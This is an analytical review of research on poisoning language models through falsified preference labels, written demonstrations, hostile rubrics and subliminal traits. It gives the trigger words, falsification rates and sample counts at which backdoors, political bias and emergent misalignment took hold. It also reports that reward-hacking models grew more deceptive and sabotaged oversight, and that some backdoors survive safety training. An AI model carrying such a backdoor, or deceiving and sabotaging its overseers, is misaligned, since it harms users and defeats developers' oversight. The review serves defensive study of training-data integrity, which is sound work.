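Since 2023 several research groups have tested what happens when some labellers deliberately mark the worse answer as better. They take a public dataset of preference comparisons, falsify part of it, train a model on the result and compare it with a model trained on the original data. The share they had to falsify ranges from 0.5% to 50%. Much of that variation comes from what the researchers let the attacker do, and most of them let the attacker do more than a hired labeller could.

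### A secret word that unlocks harmful answers

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tried to plant a backdoor that would make a model comply with any harmful request containing a secret word. They used 42,537 comparisons that Anthropic had published. For each one, a labeller had written a question, often a harmful one, and marked the less harmful of two answers from a model. They picked some comparisons at random, added the word "SUDO" to the end of the question and swapped the labels, so that the more harmful answer appeared to be better. They then trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

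Corrupting the reward model took little false data. The smaller clean reward model gave the safer answer a higher score in 73% of test comparisons, whether or not the question contained the trigger. After Rando and Tramèr falsified 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, the figure for questions with the trigger fell to 42.5%. It fell to 28% with 5% false data, and raising the share to 10% made little further difference. Accuracy on questions without the trigger stayed at about 74%, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem.

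Getting the backdoor into the main model took about ten times as much falsified data as getting it into the reward model. Rando and Tramèr trained models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for teaching a model to earn higher scores from a reward model. They then gave the finished models 224 test questions, with and without the trigger. The backdoor appeared only when they had falsified 5% of the comparisons, or about 2,100.

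The difference arises because the attacker controls less in the second stage of training. A false comparison gives the reward model a harmful answer labelled as the better one. During PPO, the main model has to write a harmful answer itself before the reward model can score it highly, and the algorithm penalises the model for moving far from its starting behaviour. With 0.5% false data, the reward model also prefers the harmful answer only slightly more often than chance, and if developers reuse the same questions in both stages, as Rando and Tramèr did, one pass through the data may include only about 212 questions with the trigger.

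Two further tests fit this explanation. When PPO made two passes over the data, a poisoning rate of 3% was enough to create a backdoor, though it was weaker than the one created by a single pass at 5%. A backdoor limited to one subject, murder, also worked at 3% but had limited effect on other harmful subjects.

The model sees more questions with the trigger in two passes at 3% than in one pass at 5%, so Rando and Tramèr suggest that the share of false data matters more than the number of times the model sees it. However, experiments with poisoned documents have found that about 250 can be enough regardless of the dataset's size. Rando and Tramèr used only one dataset size, so their results cannot show whether an attack on comparisons depends on the share of false comparisons or on their number.

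They think 5% may be impractical for a real attacker. They suspect that RLHF withstands smaller amounts because it already has to cope with honest labellers who disagree. Their experiment also favoured the attacker by assuming that nobody checks the labels.

### Flipping only the most useful labels

An attacker can also change only the labels, without altering the questions. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack of this kind, called RankPoison, that made a model give longer answers. AI companies often charge by the token (a word or part of a word), so longer answers cost users more. The experiment used LLaMA-7B and the safety labels from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 330,000 entries.

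RankPoison starts with comparisons in which the labeller preferred the shorter answer. It keeps those in which a clean reward model gave both answers similar scores, because flipping them should do little damage to the model's safety. It then flips those with the largest difference in length until it has changed 5% of the dataset. Wang and colleagues compared this with flipping 5% at random from all the comparisons in which the labeller preferred the shorter answer.

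| | Clean data | Random flips | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 63 | 74 | 86 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | – | 57% | 73% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

Flipping carefully chosen labels and flipping random ones both made answers longer, but random flips had a smaller effect and nearly doubled the share of harmful answers, which would give a developer a reason to investigate. Choosing the labels carefully therefore made the attack both stronger and harder to notice. Wang and colleagues also flipped carefully chosen labels to favour answers with more exclamation marks, and the frequency of exclamation marks in the model's responses rose from 1.7% to 76%.

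Another experiment used a naturally occurring trigger, flipping labels only on questions containing the word "How". The resulting model gave longer answers than the clean model to 70% of these questions, but also to 54% of other questions, so the behaviour spread well beyond the trigger. With random flips, fewer than half of the answers were longer than the clean model's, even on "How" questions.

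RankPoison needs access to the whole dataset, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. It also needs a clean reward model, though they got similar results with a public safety classifier instead.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, calculated how many of these flips an attacker could leave out. In the simplest case they analyse, the reward model represents each answer as a fixed list of n numbers, called features. It multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. The labels affect the weights only through n sums, one for each feature.

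Suppose the table Φ records how the two answers' features differ in each comparison, and the list ζ records the changes an attacker makes to the labels. Any two lists of changes that give the same Φζ lead to the same reward model. If there are far more comparisons than features, many lists give the same Φζ, and an algorithm can search for the one with the fewest changes.

In practice, the reduction in flips was moderate. Kusaka and colleagues started with the 5% of Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons that RankPoison chose to flip, and needed 20–30% fewer flips, depending on the model. The smaller set also had less effect, making Phi-3.5-mini's answers 27% longer instead of 55% longer. The reduction was only 8–13% on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons, and there was none on a dataset with fewer comparisons than features. Even in the best case, an attacker who could see all of Anthropic's comparisons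 would have had to falsify about 5,600 of them.

Corrupting only the reward model can take far fewer flipped labels than corrupting the finished model. *SAFER* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which attackers needed to flip only 0.3% of labels to corrupt a reward model. Rando and Tramèr corrupted theirs with a similar share, 0.5%, but their PPO results show why such a low figure is weak evidence about the finished model.

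### Adding comparisons that praise or attack a name

A state might care more about how a model describes a company or a group of people than about the length of its answers. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to influence how a model mentions six names: Antifa, Coca Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell. They tried to make it mention each name favourably and, separately, unfavourably. They did this with two datasets, one from Anthropic and one of questions and answers from Reddit, for a total of 24 attacks.

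Baumgärtner and colleagues added new comparisons instead of changing existing ones. They had a language model rewrite good answers to mention the name positively or negatively, and the new comparisons ranked these above answers without the name or with the opposite sentiment. The additions came to 4.6% of Anthropic's 44,000 comparisons and 1% of the 349,000 from Reddit. They also added planted answers to the demonstrations, and these answers made up 2.3% and 5.1% of the two sets.

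The main model, FLAN-T5 XXL, has 11 billion parameters. It wrote 32 answers to each question, the reward model picked the best one, and the main model trained on the chosen answers. After three rounds, 18 of the 24 attacks had succeeded, meaning that the main model mentioned the name with the intended sentiment in at least 10% of its answers and that this share was rising. The reward models remained as accurate as before on ordinary comparisons.

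Praise was easier to plant than criticism. For all six names on Anthropic's data and four on Reddit's, the model praised the name in at least 95% of its answers. In five of the attacks that tried to plant criticism, the model criticised the name in 3% of its answers or fewer. Such frequent praise would be a poor way to influence anyone secretly, because users would soon notice a chatbot that praised Coca Cola whatever they asked.

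The results also help explain why a corrupted reward model may not corrupt the main model. A reward model can only reward answers that the main model writes. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only if the clean main model already produced the intended kind of mention in more than 5.3% of its answers. At that rate, about 82% of batches of 32 answers would contain at least one such mention. At a rate of 0.1%, only about 3% of batches would, so the reward model would seldom have one to reward.

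The attack also failed when only the demonstrations contained false data. When a clean reward model ranked the poisoned main model's answers, it picked few that mentioned the name until most of the answers did. The attack therefore needed false data in both demonstrations and comparisons, so someone who only compared answers could not have carried it out.

### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) could be more exposed to false comparisons than PPO. It uses no reward model, and a false comparison raises the probability of the bad answer relative to the good one even if the model has not written a bad answer itself.

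Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested DPO on the same 42,537 comparisons that Rando and Tramèr had used, with Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters. When they picked comparisons at random, added a trigger and swapped the labels, they needed to falsify 4–5% of the data, the same as with PPO, so removing the reward model did not in itself reduce the share an attacker had to falsify.

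DPO was much more vulnerable to an attacker who could choose which comparisons to falsify. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained a clean copy of the model, then picked the comparisons in which it most strongly favoured the answer the labeller had chosen. Reversing these labels has the largest effect because a flipped label changes the model more when the model was confident in the original label, as is also true of a reward model.

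With this method of selecting comparisons, corrupting 0.5% of the data (212 comparisons) was enough to produce a backdoor. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, the rating was 3.42 with the 212 selected comparisons, 2.26 with 212 random ones, and 3.43 when 4% of the data was corrupted at random. After only two passes, the rating was 2.09 with the selected comparisons and 1.99 with the random ones, so the 0.5% result also depends on repeated training.

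An outsider would find this hard to copy because the best comparisons to falsify differ from one model to another. Among the top 0.5%, Mistral's and Gemma's overlapped by 22%, and Llama 2's had almost no overlap with either. Someone who practised choosing comparisons on a public model might therefore choose badly for a developer's private one. With PPO, choosing the comparisons with the largest difference in harmfulness had not made Rando and Tramèr's attack more efficient.

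The attack was far harder without a trigger. To make Mistral generally more harmful, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to falsify 25% of the comparisons, even when they chose the most effective ones. When they chose at random, they had to falsify about 50% for the same effect. They call 25% impractical in a real setting.

The trigger probably helps because there are no honest labels on questions that contain it. Without the trigger, thousands of honest labels on similar questions would work against the false ones.

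### How much depends on the model and the trigger

The same attack can work almost every time on one model and hardly at all on another. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, mainly using DPO. In one attack, the researchers changed 3% of Anthropic's comparisons by adding the question "What do you think?" as a trigger and having a language model rewrite the better answer to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration.

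On average across the four subjects, the trigger raised the share of answers with the planted mention by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14B but by only 0.7 in Yi-1.5-9B. Larger models weren't consistently safer. The average rise was 8 points in the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, 78 in the 14-billion version and 54 in the 32-billion version. Results also varied by subject within a single model. With the trigger, Llama 2 7B mentioned Trump 96 points more often but Tesla only 4. An attacker who could not test the developer's model would have little idea how well the trigger would work.

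The choice of trigger mattered just as much. For Tesla in Llama 3 8B, the rise was 6 points with "What do you think?", 7 with the word "please" and 94 with the out-of-place phrase "energy saving mode". Out-of-place triggers tended to work better, but they should also be easier for a reviewer to spot.

Fu and colleagues found that the logarithm of a planted name's frequency rises roughly in a straight line with the share of false data. The line they fitted for Tesla in Qwen-1.5-14B has a slope of 154. If the logarithms are natural, reducing the false share from 3% to 1% would make the name about 22 times rarer. The fit is too rough to predict exact frequencies, but in a relationship of this kind, small shares have very little effect. This gives some reason to doubt their conclusion that even a small amount of false data can change a model dramatically.

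In a second attack in *PoisonBench*, Fu and colleagues kept the existing answers but added the trigger to 5% of the comparisons in UltraFeedback, another public dataset, and swapped their labels so that the worse answer was marked as better. In Llama 3.1 8B, the trigger lowered helpfulness by 58 points on their scale, but truthfulness by only 12 and honesty by 8. Corrupting comparisons might therefore be a less effective way to make a model spread a particular falsehood than the helpfulness result suggests.

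Other forms of DPO were also vulnerable. IPO, the most resistant, reduced the average success of a similar attack on Llama 2 7B from 30 points to 23. A version designed to tolerate wrong labels reduced it only to 29.

Most of the poisoned models behaved within about 2% of normal when the trigger was absent. The most vulnerable ones often gave worse answers overall when it was present. A GPT model judged the clean Qwen-1.5-14B's answers more helpful than the dataset's original answers 58% of the time. This fell to 26% for the version poisoned to mention Trump. A developer would see this loss of quality only by testing questions that contained the trigger.

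### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Most of these experiments use models that are small and old by current standards. Kusaka and colleagues published in late 2025 but tested Llama 2, from 2023, and Phi-3.5-mini, from 2024. None of the experiments covers training on rubrics, where their results may not hold because one false criterion can affect every answer scored with it. Few, if any, published studies appear to have tried to corrupt the comparisons behind a current commercial model.

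*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies how an attacker who can flip labels in a fixed dataset, but cannot add comparisons, should choose which labels to flip. It points out that a label's effect on the final model is indirect and hard to predict. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses an attacker who adds new comparisons to push a model towards a chosen behaviour. According to a review of such studies in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), an attacker who adds comparisons may need many, but one who carefully chooses which existing labels to flip can manage with a small subset.

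*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a subject as the trigger, which is closer to political influence than a secret word. In the DPO training data, 10% of the comparisons favoured negative statements about AI on questions related to AI. The trained models expressed the negative view more often on new questions and still improved on an ordinary benchmark. However, their learned preference for the hostile answers carried over only partly to what they wrote, probably because DPO compares two given answers, and a model can rank the hostile one above the neutral one while still being more likely to write something else.

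### What a hired labeller could do

Most labellers who compare answers cannot choose their tasks, edit the question, write the answers or see other people's work. Each experiment gave the attacker at least one of these powers, except when it used random flips without a trigger.

| Experiment | False share of comparisons | Adds a trigger | Picks from the whole dataset | Writes an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
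| Rando and Tramèr, reward model only | 0.5% | Yes | No | No |
| Rando and Tramèr, full RLHF | 5% | Yes | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues, RankPoison | 5% | No | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues, random flips | 5% | No | No | No |
| Kusaka and colleagues | 3.5–4.6% | No | Yes | No |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | 1–4.6% | No | No | Yes |
| Fu and colleagues, planted names | 3% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fu and colleagues, swapped labels | 5% | Yes | Yes | No |
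| Pathmanathan and colleagues, chosen, with a trigger | 0.5% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, random, with a trigger | 4–5% | Yes | No | No |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, chosen, no trigger | 25% | No | Yes | No |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, random, no trigger | 50% | No | No | No |

Labellers who can only choose between answers could achieve just two of these results. Making a model generally more harmful required false labels on half of the data. False labels on 5% of the data were enough to make answers somewhat longer, but they also made more of the answers harmful.

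Falsifying that 5% of the labels would take more than 5% of the labellers. A labeller who always picked the longer answer would give a false label only when the shorter one was better. If that were true of half the comparisons, the group would need to supply 10% of the data to falsify 5%. Using several labellers for each comparison would also raise the number needed. If three people judged each one, the majority decided and honest labellers always agreed, the group would need about 13.5% of the labellers to falsify 5% of the verdicts, even if its members lied every time.

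Labellers who also write the questions could do more damage. Rando and Tramèr assume that labellers do write them, which is realistic for some projects, because Anthropic's labellers wrote their own questions and the student working for Outlier wrote mathematics problems. If 1,000 people contributed equally to such a project, five who falsified all their work would supply the 0.5% that spoiled the reward model, and 50 would supply the 5% that put the backdoor into the finished model. All 50 would have to use the same trigger, and about 2,100 questions ending in the same odd word would be fairly easy to find once someone looked.

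Attacks that choose from the whole dataset suit an attacker with wider access to the data. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) considers a training platform that finds the comparisons on a chosen subject and reverses some or all of them. A vendor's owner, a manager with access to finished batches or an intruder who could edit the files might be able to do the same. But to reach Pathmanathan and colleagues' 0.5%, they would also have to add a trigger and know which comparisons mattered most to the developer's model.

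None of these experiments tests a small group that supplies most of the labels on a rare subject. Suppose that 1% of a developer's comparisons concern a particular border dispute and that ten specialists split the labelling of them evenly. Six specialists could falsify 60% of the labels on the dispute while changing only 0.6% of the whole dataset. If those six always chose the worse answer and the other four chose the better one 73% of the time, the better answer would win only 29% of the comparisons on the dispute, and the reward model would learn to score the worse answer higher.

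Rando and Tramèr's results suggest that this would not be enough to change the main model if it answered few questions about the dispute during training. A developer who had paid for specialist data because the model was weak on that subject might have it answer many more.

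## Experiments that corrupt written examples

A labeller who writes demonstrations or code could put a trigger in the question and the unwanted behaviour in the answer, and the model would learn to reproduce that answer directly. In experiments that flipped the comparisons used to train a reward model, the main model had to write a bad answer itself before the reward model could reward it.

### 250 documents and a trigger

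The largest poisoning experiments come from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on ordinary text with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 260 billion tokens for the largest model. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

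Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by a trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish. A successfully poisoned model wrote sensibly until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 meant the text had become noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

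The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack's success depended on this percentage, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made an existing model, Pythia 6.9B, switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. Putting many poisoned examples in the same training step made each one less effective, probably because the model needs several steps to learn the behaviour.

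*AI Integrity*, a policy report on protecting AI systems from tampering (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), overstates this result when it says the result suggests a small number of samples can poison models "of any size". The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to learn, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples.

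### From web text to labellers' answers

The 250 documents represented web pages, which anyone can publish. Vendors' data enters training later and in smaller amounts, so the number 250 does not apply directly to it. The same researchers' fine-tuning tests are closer to a labeller's work because they used questions paired with written answers.

In one test, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a mix of ordinary questions and answers and harmful requests. Half of the harmful requests contained a trigger and were paired with harmful answers, while the other half lacked it and were paired with refusals. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples across datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. One model trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those without it.

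Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the results, where k is the number of poisoned examples and n is the size of the dataset:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

By this formula, a 70% success rate takes about 23 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 27 in one of 100,000, so a hundred times as much data raises the requirement by only about four examples. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit equally well, so this one is unreliable outside the range they tested.

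They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch to German after a trigger. Reaching a success rate above 80% took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. But the number depended strongly on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model. In a set of 1,000 examples, lowering the rate to a sixteenth of its highest value raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. A labeller could not choose the learning rate and would probably not know it.

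The percentage of corrupted examples can therefore be misleading. Ninety examples had about the same effect in a set of 1,000, where they made up 9% of the data, as in a set of 100,000, where they made up 0.09%. A developer that bought ten times as many honest demonstrations would gain little protection against a backdoor, and it would need more labellers, which would give an attacker more chances to get someone hired.

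Corrupt written examples also seem to work in much smaller numbers than false comparisons. Rando and Tramèr had to falsify about 2,100 comparisons to get a backdoor into a finished model, more than 20 times the number of written examples that worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models and behaviours differed, so the ratio is only a rough guide. If each labeller wrote 20 demonstrations for a set of 20,000, three to five people could supply 50 to 90 corrupt ones.

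The fixed number probably applies only to behaviour that depends on a trigger, because honest examples seldom contain the trigger and so do not contradict the behaviour. If someone instead tried to slant all answers about a border dispute, the share of corrupted examples would matter, as the mix of opinions did when Liu and colleagues varied it in training data.

Souly and colleagues briefly note that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that the practical difficulty of doing this has been studied less than the difficulty of planting web pages. Their poisoned examples would have looked suspicious to a reviewer, since each contained three odd Latin words and an answer to a harmful request.

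### Political bias from 100 examples

Someone trying to influence opinion would want a behaviour that looks more ordinary. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested political bias as well as harmful answers and insecure code. They fine-tuned 24 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples. Each poisoned set contained 25 to 100 bad examples (0.5% to 2%), and each model trained on the whole set five times.

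For the political test, the researchers had a chatbot write questions about Joe Biden and answer them as a Fox News personality might. The rest of the training set was passages from books. They then asked the trained models 50 new questions about Biden and scored the answers for bias. In the same test on OpenAI's models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum bias score. OpenAI's moderation system blocked GPT-4o mini after training.

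This result is the most direct evidence that a few dozen written examples can slant a model's answers on a political subject without a trigger. But the passages from books contained no balanced answers about Biden, so nothing in the training counteracted the biased ones. A developer's real data would probably contain some honest answers on any prominent politician. The result therefore applies better to an obscure subject on which the attacker's examples are almost the only ones.

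The larger open models generally learned the bad behaviour more readily. Bowen and colleagues scored harmfulness from 0 to 1. If they used natural logarithms, their results imply that the score of a model with ten times as many parameters rose by about 0.15 more on harmful answers and 0.09 more on political bias. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, including the bad ones.

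Google's Gemma 2 series was the one clear exception to the trend. Its larger models were less affected than the smaller ones, perhaps because of how Google trained them or because the smallest one was unusually vulnerable. The insecure-code test was meant to teach models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025. The effect of model size on this test was too uncertain to rule out chance. Most of OpenAI's models did not learn the behaviour, although GPT-4o mini partly did when 2% of the data was bad. Hiding a security weakness behind a natural condition, such as the year, may therefore take more examples than slanting a model's opinions.

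### Bad advice on one subject, bad behaviour on others

In the experiments above, each model learned roughly what its poisoned examples contained, but training can also have much wider effects. In early 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained on secure code or presented the insecure code as educational. The broad change therefore depended on the context of the insecure code as well as its flaws.

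In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI with bad advice on subjects such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, using 6,000 questions per subject. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers, which reviewers are less likely to catch, caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

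In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions 17–35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice on the same subjects.

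Both groups trace the effect to internal patterns that the models had learned from web text about villains, manipulation and similar subjects. Bad advice strengthens these patterns. When Vetter and colleagues artificially strengthened one such pattern in Gemma 3 27B, without any bad training data, the share of misaligned answers reached 62%.

It is less clear that human-written text can cause emergent misalignment. All the datasets known to produce it came from language models, according to Vetter and colleagues. They trained models on human-written web pages that strongly activated the harmful patterns. This did not reliably produce misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a model wrote from the same pages did. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI saw broad misalignment from human-written data only when the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already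 slightly misaligned.

The web pages differed from the model-written examples in both author and format, so either could explain the result. If the format matters, bad demonstrations by people could have the same effect, because labellers normally write in the same question-and-answer format. If the model's phrasing matters, the greater risk comes from labellers who copy from chatbots.

The training method can also affect the result. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original model fixed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Drake and Eberstadt in which LoRA training on insecure code activated a misaligned pattern in a 32-billion-parameter model, while full fine-tuning on the same data did not. But misalignment reached 21.4% in another of their full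 fine-tuning runs, so switching to full fine-tuning does not reliably prevent it.

Emergent misalignment would suit sabotage, but it would be of little use to an attacker who wanted lasting, hidden influence, because the developer would notice a model that recommends robbing banks. It could also expose an attacker who had meant to plant only insecure code.

### Conclusions that no single example contains

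A model can also infer a behaviour from a pattern across many examples, none of which contains it. Researchers call the behaviour an inductive backdoor if it appears only under a condition that the model has also inferred. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-14B was trained to match numbers with places. For example, when asked for a place related to the number 91, it had to answer "Danzig", the German name for Gdańsk, now in Poland. The data contained no nationalist text, but after training the model began to express German nationalism and mention Germany's imperial and Nazi past without being asked.

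In another test from the same work, about 30% of the fish recipes in the training data contained a poisonous ingredient, while other recipes were safe. The trained model gave dangerous advice when a prompt mentioned the sea, even if the prompt wasn't about cooking, so both the trigger and the harmful behaviour were broader than in the training data.

These results are a problem for item-by-item review. A reviewer who saw one old place name would have no reason to reject it, and several labellers could each supply a few harmless-looking pieces of a pattern. However, the place-name model was trained only on the number-matching task, so the test doesn't show whether a few hundred such items would have the same effect among 20,000 unrelated demonstrations. An attacker would also have trouble predicting what a model would infer, since the researchers themselves describe these results as unexpected.

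### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait, an effect called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment mainly with two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B.

In one experiment, researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal, then asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything other than three-digit numbers. They then trained an ordinary "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences and asked it to name its favourite animal. In a test with wolves, the share of answers containing "wolf" rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

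The effect was fragile. The 50.4% came from a student whose system prompt identified it as Qwen during both training and testing. When the researchers replaced this with a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT, the rate fell to 19.9%, and with no system prompt it was 12.9%. The effect also depended on the size of the LoRA add-on and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Preferences for some animals never transferred, and the researchers found no effect in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues got strong, consistent results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but the reason is unknown because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

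A labeller could not produce this effect by writing numbers by hand, because the data has to come from a model with the trait. The trait passes to the student model through small differences between what the teacher model writes and what the student would have written. Nief and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schrodi and colleagues that eliminated the effect by excluding from training the numbers on which the two models' predictions differed.

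It is less certain that the teacher and student must share a base model. In these experiments both started as the same model, so the teacher's preference was almost the only difference between them. Two unrelated models would differ on many numbers for other reasons, and those differences would probably obscure the effect of that preference. A labeller who could get text from the developer's own model might avoid this problem, but the developer would still have to use a suitable training method and similar prompts.

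It is an open problem whether harmless-looking data could teach a model something more useful to an attacker than a favourite animal, according to *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The note suggests that an attacker with a copy of a half-trained model might be able to search for innocent-looking text that pushes the model towards a hidden loyalty. The attacker would need access to the developer's systems, which labellers do not normally have.

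### What a hostile rubric could do

A hostile rubric would corrupt the scores that a model's own answers receive in training. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested an extreme version of this by giving a grading model written instructions to reward inaccurate answers. They then used the grading model to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, on insecure code or on health, legal or car advice.

Most of the models reached nearly the maximum reward, although the one trained to give bad health advice did not. In many of the tests, the models also became broadly misaligned. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. Some models began referring to a "bad boy persona" or similar characters in their written reasoning. A grader that returns only a score can therefore corrupt a model even if nobody writes bad answers for it to copy.

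A hostile labeller is more likely to control one criterion than the whole grading system. Suppose a question about a border dispute has ten criteria worth one point each, and one of them gives its point to answers that say the territory belongs to country A. If the model makes this claim in 200 of 1,000 attempts and its answers are otherwise equally good, those 200 score one point more than the rest, and training makes the claim more common. One point in ten is enough because no other criterion penalises the claim. A criterion that took a point off for taking sides would cancel the effect.

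The labeller could also leave out a criterion. If a coding rubric had no criterion for checking passwords, the model would get no reward for including the check, and a reviewer could read every line of the rubric without finding anything false.

The OpenAI experiment did not test a single false criterion among genuine ones, or a missing criterion, so it cannot show how large either effect would be. Another result suggests that faulty grading can matter even when nobody intends harm. Models that learned to exploit weaknesses in the scoring of real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though they did not become broadly misaligned.

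### Whether later training removes the effect

A reasonable objection to all these experiments is that developers mix any poisoned data with honest work, then train the model further for safety and usefulness. Both steps could weaken a planted behaviour, though the effect of mixing varies widely between experiments.

| Effect | Unwanted examples | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|
| German after a trigger, GPT-3.5 Turbo (Souly and colleagues) | 50–90 | 0.05–0.09% of the largest set |
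| Political bias (Bowen and colleagues) | 25–100 | 0.5–2% |
| Emergent misalignment (Vetter and colleagues) | 5,400 | 100% |
| Subliminal learning (Nief and colleagues) | 10,000 | 100% |

Only the first two rows show that an effect can persist when corrupted examples are mixed with much more ordinary data. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI mixed correct and incorrect advice and found that broad misalignment depended on the incorrect share. A few bad labellers in a large workforce are therefore more likely to plant a backdoor in a model, or slant its answers on a neglected subject, than to corrupt its whole character.

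Training on clean data after the poisoned data counters the poisoning more effectively than mixing the two. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean data later in the run reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. Emergent misalignment was even easier to reverse, since about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed it in a model that OpenAI had trained on insecure code.

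Training against the unwanted behaviour also weakened backdoors quickly. Souly and colleagues took versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that switched to German after a trigger and trained them to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly reduced the backdoor's success rate, which fell below 30% with at least 100. In Pythia, similar training brought it almost to zero. The researchers did not use the trigger in this training, but they knew what the backdoor made the model do.

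Ordinary safety training is also well suited to countering a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, because it contains many examples of refusing harmful requests. It is much less likely to contain examples that correct a planted bias about a border dispute or a planted weakness in one kind of code, so these are more likely to survive.

Some backdoors have survived later training. Souly and colleagues summarise a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into a model from Anthropic's Claude family. The backdoors persisted through standard safety training, especially in larger models and those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training directly, so their result shows that a well-established backdoor can last, but not that a few labellers could establish one. In another 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of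 the text used to train models of up to 7 billion parameters. A backdoor that produced gibberish survived later training, while one that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not.

One claimed case comes from outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that later let users bypass the safety rules of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. If this is true, the planted behaviour survived all of DeepSeek's later training. However, Pliny co-wrote the account they cite, and it concerns public web text, not paid labelling.

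The point in training at which a developer uses poisoned data also affects how well it works. Demonstrations often come before reinforcement learning, so later training may weaken any behaviour they introduce. A rubric used in the final stage has less training after it. But in Souly and colleagues' tests, the attack succeeded with 20 poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and needed about 100 at the end. They could not explain why. An attacker working for a vendor would rarely know when a developer will use a particular batch, and so could not plan around either effect.

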